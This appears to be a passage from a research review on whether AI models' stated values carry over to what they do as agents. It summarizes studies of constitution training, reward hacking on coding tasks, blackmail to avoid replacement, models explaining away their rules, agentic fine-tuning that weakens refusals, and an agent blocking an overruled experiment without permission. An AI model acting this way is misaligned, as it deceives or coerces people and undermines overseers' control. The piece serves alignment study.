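The persona view's central prediction for agents is that good character should carry over from words to acts. Some evidence from outside agentic work supports this. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. But the model gave up nothing by answering in German, and no one was rewarding it for doing otherwise.

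*It's Just a Small Weapon* is a harder test. The researchers wrote a five-rule constitution for gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model should avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six particular cheeses and favor America. They trained it first on synthetic documents that described the rules, then with supervised fine-tuning on answers it had written with the constitution in view, and finally with reinforcement learning in which an AI judge checked its answers against the constitution.

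The training clearly changed the models' stated preferences. They now almost always picked the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did. They also gamed the grading less often on text tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how many times it used words like "grateful". But they cheated about as often as before on one set of coding tasks with tests that only cheating could pass. In an agentic test of harmful behavior, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third took them about as often. This large change in words without an improvement in conduct looks much like the pattern the persona view denies. The comparison isn't perfect, since the original model already partly followed the rule against harm and so had less room to improve there than on cheese.

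The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking their rules. In one experiment, an AI judge rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests disguised as math problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60 percent in that time and roughly caught up by step 120. Continuing to reward models for following their constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65 percent. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm changed about as slowly as the others, so the rule did not explain the slower change.

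In the other experiment, the models worked as coding agents on tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating on one set of new coding tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. The traits fared differently under these two kinds of training:

| Trait | What happened |
|---|---|
| Preference for certain cheeses | Mostly survived both |
| Preference for America | Often eroded, even when the reward didn't oppose the character |
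| Honesty on factual questions | Barely declined after training on harmful requests, but declined in one version after training on cheating |
| Not gaming the grading of text tasks | Partly survived training on cheating; the models did it about half as often as the original model |
| Not cheating on coding tasks | Did not survive training on cheating |
| Refusing disguised harmful requests | Did not survive training on harmful requests |

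Rewarding the models for cheating as agents did not make them cheat everywhere, and it produced almost no severe emergent misalignment. Training meant to improve their behavior also carried over only weakly. During the coding experiment, the researchers devoted about a quarter of each training step to conversational questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, but this did not reduce cheating on the coding tasks.

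The results on harmful requests are more favorable to the persona view. That training used only text answers, but it made every model take harmful actions more often in the agentic test.

The character-trained models also kept referring to their rules while breaking them. Ninety-two percent of their harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model after the same training was 34 percent. The persona account can accommodate this result, since people also explain away their own rules, but the result gives developers little reason to expect that teaching a model rules will make it follow them.

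### Do reasons make rules carry over better?

If training shapes a character, rules that come with reasons should generalize better than rules without them, because the model can learn more about what the Assistant is like from the reasons. *It's Just a Small Weapon* tested this with three versions of the constitution. The first gave no reasons. The second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the rule to favor America. In that version, for instance, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

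The models learned these reasons and gave them when asked to explain their choices. But the three versions were about equally harmful after training on harmful requests, and they explained away the rule against harm equally often. The two versions tested on cheating didn't clearly differ there either.

Other researchers have found more benefit from teaching reasons and background. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrations alone. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that identical fine-tuning can lead to different values depending on which specification a model studied first. The study that found less benefit may have used unhelpful reasons. American leadership in AI, for example, has little obvious connection to a rule against helping criminals, so a model that learns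 this justification may learn nothing useful about when the rule applies. That study also trained each version only once, on a single model of 20 billion parameters, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

### Why the spread is uneven

Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona account, has since written in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His admission is significant because Anthropic has put unusual effort into giving its models a consistent character and has good reason to report success.

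The persona account allows for uneven results. Marks and colleagues expect the context to affect which version of the Assistant appears, and they explicitly don't claim that it is a single coherent character. A coding environment full of broken tests might bring out a different version from a conversation about ethics. This makes the account more realistic but harder to refute, since a change of persona could explain almost any gap between words and conduct. To make a testable prediction, its supporters would have to say in advance which contexts bring out which version.

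In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning spreads misalignment broadly but unevenly across test questions. They could use the model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones would produce the worst answers. So some of the unevenness depends on how the model already represented each situation. A similar method might predict where an agent's conduct will depart from its stated values, though Zhang and colleagues studied answers to questions rather than tool calls.

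### Which kind of training produced this evidence

Most of the evidence for a shared character comes from supervised fine-tuning, and the results may not hold for preference training.

| Experiment | Type of training | What the model trained on | Where the change appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Supervised fine-tuning | Code | Professed views |
| Medical, financial and sports data | Supervised fine-tuning | Text answers | Other text answers |
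| Risky gambles | Supervised fine-tuning | Choices | Self-descriptions |
| Character training | Documents, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with an AI judge | Text | Stated preferences and some text tasks, but no fewer harmful actions |
| Disguised harmful requests | Reinforcement learning with an AI judge | Text answers | Those answers, and more harmful actions |
| Cheating on code | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Agentic coding | Other coding tasks |

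None of these experiments used comparisons between pairs of responses. The training on harmful requests comes closest, because an AI judge scored each answer much as a reward model would. Its row is also the only one in which training on text clearly changed an agent's actions. The side effects of preference training on the shopping assistants, such as fewer refusals to reveal private email addresses, all appeared in text.

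Supervised fine-tuning may also form much of an assistant's character before preference training begins. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. It resorted to blackmail in a contrived agentic scenario, while other models in their comparison did not. They traced this mostly to the teacher model, which had written the responses that Gemini learned to imitate. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts from the training data did not.

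## The view that the gap lies between trained and untrained situations

A third view attributes the same failures to gaps in training, rather than to raters or character. It holds that training determines how a model behaves in the kinds of situation it covers, and that developers trained assistants mostly in short chats. On this view, a model that recommends an even split but pays out a third does so because its training covered giving advice but not making payments. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, largely attribute misconduct by Anthropic's Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, to such a gap.

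On this view, preference training does not inherently affect what a model says more than what it does. If so, a model should express worse values in conversations unlike those in its training, and it should act well in agent tasks that its training covered.

### Equal rewards, different behavior

Reinforcement learning maximizes the score minus the drift penalty, averaged over the training prompts. Two models that give the same responses with the same probabilities to every training prompt therefore get the same result, however much they differ on other prompts. They also have the same loss under DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which calculate it only on training examples.

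For example, suppose two models both recommend an even split, but when given a payment tool, one pays the other team 50 percent and the second pays 33 percent. If no training prompt includes the tool, both models receive the same reward. If one prompt in a thousand includes it, and an unfair payment scores two points lower, their average rewards differ by only 0.002.

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, state this view formally and conclude that "inductive bias alone" determines behavior outside the training data. Inductive bias means the tendencies that come from a model's architecture, training algorithm and pretraining. They also explain why agents encounter situations outside the training data more often than chatbots do. Training prompts can arguably approximate the single questions people ask a chatbot, but the number of possible trajectories for an agent grows exponentially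 with their length. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences of actions.

The idea predates language-model agents. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) imagines an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red objects earn the same reward. They behave differently only when a maze contains a red object that isn't a door. Reward models have the same problem. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 of them that performed about equally well on data like their training data and found that they diverged on other data.

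This argument is sound, but it isn't enough to establish the third view. Because it compares finished models, it shows only that the reward doesn't determine how training on chat will change an agent's behavior, not that the behavior will stay the same. Someone who holds the persona view can accept this and add that models generalize through a character. The third view also depends on the empirical claim that good behavior generalizes poorly from one kind of situation to another.

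### Why safe conduct may generalize worse than skill

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) offer a reason to expect a gap between trained and untrained situations in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They argue that the details of a task affect how to do it safely more than they affect how to do it at all.

In one experiment, for example, an agent enters customer records. One task might be to create a contact with a name and phone number, and another to create a contact with a name and job title. The two tasks take almost the same clicks, but the study's safety rules require different warnings at different times. The first task requires a warning just before saving, because a phone number is personal data. The second requires a warning before the agent fills in anything, because the new contact would have neither a phone number nor an email address.

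Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple control problem. The state of a system depends on its previous state, the agent's action and random disturbances, and the task specifies which deviations are penalized. Each task has a best controller, or rule for choosing actions. The best controller is different if the agent must also be safe, which here means performing as well as possible under the worst disturbances. Slutzky and colleagues measure the largest change in the best controller per unit of change in the task, called the Lipschitz constant. Functions with a high Lipschitz constant are generally harder to learn from examples.

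They show that the constant with safety is at least c times the constant without it. For a system with one variable, where an action's effect and its cost are both set to 1, their formula reduces to

c = 1 / (6a)

where a is the share of the current state that persists to the next step. If a is 0.05, c is about 3.3, so the safe controller changes with the task at least 3.3 times as sharply. If a is 0.2, c is 0.83, and the theorem doesn't say which constant is larger. In simulations, the constant with safety was consistently higher even in cases the theorem doesn't settle.

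The experiments compared students that imitated a safe teacher with students that imitated one that ignored safety. In one experiment, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to 30 target positions, and the researchers tested it on ten others. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another prepared for gusts with a force of up to 20 percent of the quadcopter's weight. In the customer-records experiment, the student was Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The student trained on 24 types of task and was tested on six new ones. It was not given the safety rules, so it had to infer them from the teacher's actions.

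| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Prepares for gusts | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The quadcopter figures are squared errors relative to the size of the teacher's action, in ten-thousandths. The customer-record figures are the share of actions that didn't match the teacher's. In both experiments, students imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on their training tasks. On new tasks, the quadcopter errors were six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with an unsafe one. The language model's error barely rose on new tasks with the unsafe teacher but rose by more than nine percentage points with the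 safe one.

The language-model result is weaker than it looks because an action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's text exactly, and the safety warnings are free text. The safe teacher took 2,673 steps and the unsafe one took 2,349, so about 12 percent of the safe teacher's steps were extra. A student that gave every required warning in different words could therefore produce much of the nine-point gap. Slutzky and colleagues compared imitation errors rather than violations of the safety rules. They also studied only imitation, so the results may not hold for preference training.

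If the argument is right, it could explain why what models say seems to generalize better than what they do, even when training covers both equally. Good replies to harmful requests are much alike, whereas safe conduct varies with the details. The argument also implies that training an agent to act safely on some tasks won't be enough to make it safe on others.

### When agent training weakens earlier safety training

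Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests before they teach it to work as an agent, and the agent training data rarely include harmful requests. A model that refuses harmful tasks and one that does whatever it's told can match harmless demonstrations equally well, so training on them doesn't favor either.

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) trained models with supervised fine-tuning on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding, then gave them harmful tasks in the same domain.

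| Model and domain | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 33% → 64% | 26% → 7% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 21% → 55% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 49% → 60% | 3% → 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
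| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

The models completed more harmful tasks in all eight comparisons, but partly because they had become more capable. Llama's success rate on harmless web tasks, for example, rose from 2 to 22 percent, and the skills needed for those tasks also help with harmful ones. Llama's results on code are better evidence of a loss of safety, because its success rate on harmless tasks stayed at 72 percent while it completed many more harmful tasks and refused fewer.

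Refusals fell in six of the eight comparisons, but most models had refused few of these tasks to begin with. That fits the third view, since their original safety training probably included little web browsing or code execution. The fine-tuned models could still refuse. When Hahm and colleagues started the models' responses with a suitable sentence about ethics, refusals rose by an average of 66 percentage points on web tasks, with little loss of performance on harmless ones.

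Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen-2.5 models and Llama-3.2-3B to answer factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended on the answer and its format, not on whether a search was harmful. They then gave the models 871 harmful requests. An AI judge scored the refusals, answers and search queries from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest.

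In ordinary use, the models still refused harmful requests after search training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.8 for refusal before the training and 92.5 after it, and it often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one about the legal consequences of money laundering. But when the researchers made the models search before they could decline, the safety score of Qwen's queries fell from 72 to as low as 23, and Llama's from 41 to 13. The models often followed one harmful search with several more.

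These drops of almost 70 percent are the study's main result, but they come from comparing the search-trained models with and without the forced search. Measuring the effect of search training requires comparing those models with the original ones under the same conditions. On 271 of the requests, the original Qwen and Llama models scored only about 36 and 28 when forced to search, so their queries were already fairly unsafe before search training made them worse. The abstract of *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives larger maximum drops, including 82.4 percent for query safety, and reports that the decline can appear within 50 training steps.

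Words and actions sometimes diverged within a single response. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for the safety of its queries, even when no one forced it to search. Yang and colleagues suggest that the refusals come from instruction tuning and the harmful searches from search training. If so, each kind of training shaped the behavior it covered, as the third view would predict. But someone who thinks training changes words more than actions would also expect a model to refuse in words and still run harmful searches.

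Agent training can also affect the text a model writes. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared several fine-tuned models, including one trained on ToolACE, a set of example tool calls. Their scores on general safety benchmarks, which cover things like toxic language and truthfulness, all fell by similar amounts, but the models differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. The general decline in safety therefore can't explain the differences in conduct.

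### Predictions that separate the views

Most tests of agents can't distinguish the third view from the argument about raters, because both predict that a model trained in chat will do badly on unfamiliar agent tasks. Their predictions differ in the two middle rows of this table.

| Situation | If feedback favors words | If coverage decides |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conversation | Good stated values | Good stated values |
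| Unfamiliar conversation | Good stated values | Worse stated values |
| Agent tasks like those in training | Conduct lags behind words unless raters can see its effects | Good conduct |
| Unfamiliar agent tasks | Poor conduct | Poor conduct |

Researchers could test the second row by asking a model about fair sharing late in a long conversation, in a rare language or in the middle of an unrelated form. If the model still recommends 50 percent in all of these cases, coverage matters less than the third view implies. The shopping experiments partly support that view, since misleading talk increased far more in the shop than on political questions.

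The third row is harder to test, because including a situation in training isn't enough. Yang and colleagues' models searched throughout their training, but their reward didn't penalize harmful queries. *SafeSearch* (2026) added a reward for safe queries and a penalty for unsafe ones, which reduced search agents' harmfulness by over 70 percent on three sets of test requests without hurting their accuracy. Training can therefore improve conduct when the feedback covers it, but a search query is also text that a rater can read, so this result fits both views. A better test would train agents on payments while raters see only the final report. The simple version of the third view predicts fairer payments, while the argument about raters predicts only better reports. But even on the third view, two agents that write the same report would earn the same reward however they pay. In a defensible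 version of the view, training therefore determines only the behavior that affects the score, which brings it much closer to the argument about raters.

Some evidence counts against a strict version of this view. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on chats in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas also reduced its misconduct as an agent. Supporters can reply that the chats and the agent tasks were similar in some way that matters. But they could explain away any result like this unless they measured similarity before seeing how the model behaves.

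Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*. More varied training data can fix ordinary gaps in coverage, but they argue that no data can show how a model behaves when no one will notice a violation, because recording the violation means noticing it. They expect ordinary coverage failures to have no particular direction and to shrink as models get larger. They expect failures that depend on whether anyone will notice to favor completing the task, and to become sharper as models get better at telling when someone is watching.

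As evidence, Baum and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4 could resort to blackmail. It did so in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The scenario was equally unfamiliar in both cases, so training coverage alone doesn't easily explain the difference. But the researchers didn't assign those conclusions at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways. Baum and colleagues also mention work in which recognizing a test rarely changed a model's behavior, and the changes that did occur weren't always improvements. The increases that Hahm and colleagues found all went toward completing the task, as this account predicts. But their training data consisted of demonstrations of completing tasks, so ordinary generalization could have produced the same pattern.

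## Whether training on conversation changes what agents do

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, trained only a model's words, or only its actions, and measured how the other changed. They used pairs of multiple-choice questions. Each pair has a "word" question about the model's view and a "deed" question about what it would do in a situation where that view matters.

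For example, one of the word questions is whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. In the matching deed question, the model plays a summer camp counselor who can plan either an individual obstacle course or a set of team challenges. If the model recommends cooperation but plans the obstacle course, its answers don't match.

The full set, called the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, has 1,225 pairs. Of these, 509 concern opinions like this one, 500 concern moral principles, and 115 concern other values, such as wanting to make one's parents proud. The remaining 101 test economics, so a mismatch there may only mean that the model can't apply a concept. GPT-4 wrote the situations, and two graduate students checked them and rewrote about 15 percent.

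Xu and colleagues tested 12 models for consistency, measured as the share of pairs in which a model's answers match. Guessing gives a score of 0.50. The models' scores ranged from 0.49 for Llama-2-7B-Chat to 0.76 for GPT-4-Turbo.

### Does tuning make models less consistent?

Xu and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes the inconsistency worse. They rely on a second score, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the options instead of the options it picks:

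probability score = 1 − divergence between the word and deed probabilities

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The two scores give different pictures of what tuning did:

| Model | Matching answers, before and after tuning | Probability score, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.97 → 0.73 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.65 → 0.54 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
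| Llama-2-7B | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.96 → 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.97 → 0.82 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.96 → 0.81 |

The probability score fell for all five models, but the share of matching answers rose for three of them. This happened because a model that gives both options similar probabilities gets a high probability score whether or not its answers match. Suppose a base model gives option A a probability of 52 percent on the word question and 48 percent on the deed question. Its answers don't match, but its probability score for the pair is 0.999.

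Suppose tuning makes the model decisive, so that it gives 95 percent probability to whichever option it picks. It scores 1 on a pair when its answers match and 0.29 when they don't. If they match three quarters of the time, its average is 0.82, close to the actual result for the tuned Llama-3-70B. The undecided model would average almost 1 even if its answers matched only half the time.

The share of matching answers is the better measure here, and it shows no general decline. But it can't isolate the effect of preference training either, because four of the five models went through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the fifth, Mistral-7B, went through only supervised fine-tuning.

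### Training only words or only deeds

The second experiment is more informative because it measured the same models before and after training on either the word questions or the deed questions. Xu and colleagues used the 624 pairs about opinions and non-moral values, which have no correct answers. They trained models of six or seven billion parameters to reverse their original answers to one type of question, using four rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by four of DPO.

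If a model originally favored cooperation in both answers and training makes it say that children should compete, it should also switch its plan to the obstacle course. But if it originally recommended cooperation and planned the obstacle course, the plan already fits the new opinion and should stay the same.

Whether models were trained on words or deeds, they changed their answers to the questions they trained on far more often than their answers to questions about the other. Many of the changes on the untrained questions also went in the wrong direction. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that words are especially easy to change. It fits the coverage argument better, since each kind of training mainly affected the questions it included.

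Mistral-7B-Instruct reached a consistency of 0.86 when the researchers added newly written situations to its training data, compared with 0.71 when they only repeated the original questions. Asking models to state their guiding belief before choosing an action made less difference. It raised GPT-4's consistency from 0.76 to 0.79 but lowered ChatGLM3-6B's from 0.54 to 0.48.

These results are only weak evidence about agents. The "deeds" are choices between A and B in a described situation, and no one carries them out, so the test compares two kinds of stated value. The training also gave the models little to generalize from. It taught them which option to pick without giving a reason, and a set of reversed answers need not reflect any recognizable character. Even someone who holds the persona view might expect little carry-over from this training.

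### The blackmail evaluation

Anthropic's blackmail evaluation comes much closer to testing what a model does. The model manages email for a fictional company. It reads messages implying that the company will soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. It can then send an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancels the replacement. Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic tested 16 models in scenarios of this kind and found that the problem was not unique to its own models. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

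Some versions also give the model a goal, such as serving American interests. In one of these, a model reasoned that using the affair might be blackmail, called this "an ethical gray area" and decided that its goal came first. It evidently recognized the moral objection but did not act on it.

Kutasov and colleagues used this evaluation and two similar ones, in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They think Claude 4 models misbehaved mainly because chat-based safety training failed to remove behavior that came from pretraining. They also considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded the misconduct, or whether training in other skills had produced it as a side effect.

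When Kutasov and colleagues put a smaller Claude model through a reduced, alignment-focused version of Anthropic's training, its misconduct fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. They also say that chat-based RLHF had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat. Together, these observations resemble a pattern in which preference training improves what models say more than what they do, although they don't measure the two on a common scale.

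In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in the fiction it was trained on. This fits the persona view, because changing the character changed what the agent did. It also fits the coverage argument, because safety training had shown the model how Claude behaves, mostly in chats.

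The case against the other two explanations is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, so the rewards did not seem to be causing it. But the runs they describe used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so those runs don't rule out harm from training on coding or other skills. Hahm and colleagues found that training other models as agents on harmless tasks can make them more willing to complete harmful tasks.

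### Good examples, with and without reasons

To reduce such misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could achieve its goal by unethical means. An AI judge selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not use such means, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Although every example showed good conduct in a situation very similar to those in the three evaluations, the model's average rate of misconduct on them fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

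They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt and removed those instructions before training. The best set of instructions told the model to think about the role of AI agents, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. The responses showed the same restraint as before, with fuller explanations. In one, an assistant that could have falsified performance data explained why it wouldn't and planned to challenge the evaluation through proper channels. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3 percent.

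Both sets of transcripts showed models refraining from misconduct, and most of the improvement in results came from what the models said about it. Hidden reasoning was off in these datasets, so a user would see these explanations. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the claim that training models on what they say does not change what they do.

It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on math solutions with the final answer in a box, then checked whether it also boxed answers to other kinds of question. It did so 10.3 percent of the time. When each training response also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", which gives no reason for boxing, the rate rose to 94.5 percent.

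That supports the idea that stating a policy helps a behavior spread. But a sentence that only described the question as coming from a larger set of problems, without mentioning boxes, raised the rate to 62.5 percent. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Some of the benefit of adding reasons to Claude's training might also have come from other differences in the text, although putting answers in boxes is very different from refraining from blackmail.

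### Advice to users

A stricter test of carry-over used only the chats about users' ethical dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues' "difficult advice" dataset. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect 20 or 25 percent of the network without human approval, instead of 10 percent. Claude declines to choose a number, explains why the grid's staff and leadership should decide, and suggests automating immediate responses only when they are low-impact and easy to reverse.

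Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as a set of agent scenarios about 28 times as large:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misconduct on the three evaluations |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Agent scenarios, good conduct only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Agent scenarios, with fuller ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| Agent scenarios, with fuller ethical reasoning (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
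| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The last row may be the most revealing. Claude first answered each user with instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. A new instance of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution better. Without that rewrite, training on the answers barely reduced misconduct. Both versions used the same dilemmas, so the range of situations doesn't explain the difference. Evidently, training on conversations about ethics doesn't improve an agent's conduct just because the answers are reasonable.

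Giving advice is a very different task from managing a company's email, but the subjects were related. To create the dilemmas, the researchers started with a summary of the behavior that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and had Claude list relevant principles from the constitution. The power-grid question is partly about how much an automated system should do without human approval.

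### Results on other tests

A model might stop blackmailing people in this scenario without behaving better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also used automated audits, in which another AI model looks for misconduct in many situations. Training on agent scenarios like those in the evaluation didn't reduce misconduct in these audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior.

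Similarly, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on agent scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. In these comparisons, training on conversation improved behavior more broadly than training on agent scenarios did, the opposite of what the simplest version of the claim predicts.

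Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the evaluation, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes several such actions in simulations. In one, a project lead at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Opus 4.5, as the agent, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced such failures and used Opus 4.5 in the search, so this rate doesn't estimate how often the behavior would occur in normal use.

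### Training on documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on synthetic documents, including articles about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. These documents aren't conversations, and the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. After training on a large set of these documents and then on ordinary chat examples, the blackmail rate was 19 percent, compared with 65 percent without the documents.

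They then compared models trained on different sets of documents. Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about Claude's values also tended to blackmail less often. Few other results measure both stated values and conduct across many training runs, and here the two changed together, as the persona view predicts. But the models were also trained on different amounts of text, and longer training may have improved both without one depending on the other.

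Models could know what Claude values without fully adopting those values. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference remained even in Opus 4.5.

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team had a similar problem when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing traits it wanted the model to have. The first versions could recall the traits better than before but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team needed many weeks to get good results on behavior. This suggests that stated values can improve before behavior does, even when the training is meant to change both.

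### Model spec midtraining

Li and colleagues tested whether training a model on documents first makes later training on conversation carry over better. In their method, model spec midtraining, a model first learns to predict synthetic documents that discuss a specification of its intended behavior. Supervised fine-tuning on chats then trains it to follow that specification.

The specification written for the agent tests was about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each training chat had one question and one answer. In the tests, the model managed a company's email and discovered that the company might replace it. It could leak confidential data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

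| Model | Misconduct originally | After chats with written-out reasoning | After documents and chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column is the baseline, a version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment method. Documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5-32B, but for Qwen3-32B, chats alone reduced misconduct by 40 percentage points, compared with 47 for the full method. With enough chats, the baseline matched the full method on Qwen3-32B, and both reduced misconduct almost to zero. Training on single-turn conversation can therefore be enough to change what an agent does in this kind of test.

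Li and colleagues used models already tuned to follow instructions rather than base models. In a discussion of the work, they explain that they wanted to know whether the method would help models already in use. After the earlier tuning, the models still had high rates of misconduct, and further training on text removed most of that misconduct.

The content of the specification affected how models interpreted their rules. When it contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused them to justify harmful actions in 20 percent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 percent, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 percent. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 6 percent to 2 percent with more detailed rules and to zero with explanations. These improvements are larger than any in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, where teaching models the reasons for their rule against harm didn't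 stop them from explaining it away, but that study rewarded the models for breaking the rule after teaching them the reasons. The Decoder notes in *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* that Li and colleagues did not test their method against reinforcement learning and studied only one form of misalignment.

Misconduct can also fall because an agent has lost an ability it needs, such as sending the email for a blackmail attempt. The Google DeepMind team ran into this problem and had to distinguish models that declined to use a tool from models that no longer could. De la Fuente and Conmy found that Li and colleagues' models had become worse at answering difficult science questions. Mixing in ordinary answers written by the student model restored most of the lost ability while keeping misconduct low. The loss of ability therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement,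 although science questions don't directly test tool use.

### When the improvement fades

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it to behave well, so any improvement in behavior has to last through the later training. Kutasov and colleagues started with several versions of a smaller Claude model, some trained on constitutional documents and high-quality chats, and trained them all further with reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better afterward. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it encouraged the same kind of behavior as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

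OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained one version of a model similar to o4-mini on about 230,000 documents in which AIs chose to behave well, a second on documents in which AIs behaved badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to solve problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, with no safety training.

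On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On agent tests, such as those for secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. The blackmail test was a partial exception. The model trained on good behavior did better than the one trained on bad behavior, but surprisingly, both did better than the model trained on neither.

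This makes the blackmail test look less reliable as a measure of good character. The documents may have made AI misbehavior more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The OpenAI researchers also suggest that such documents may help models recognize tests. If so, better scores might not mean better conduct outside a test.

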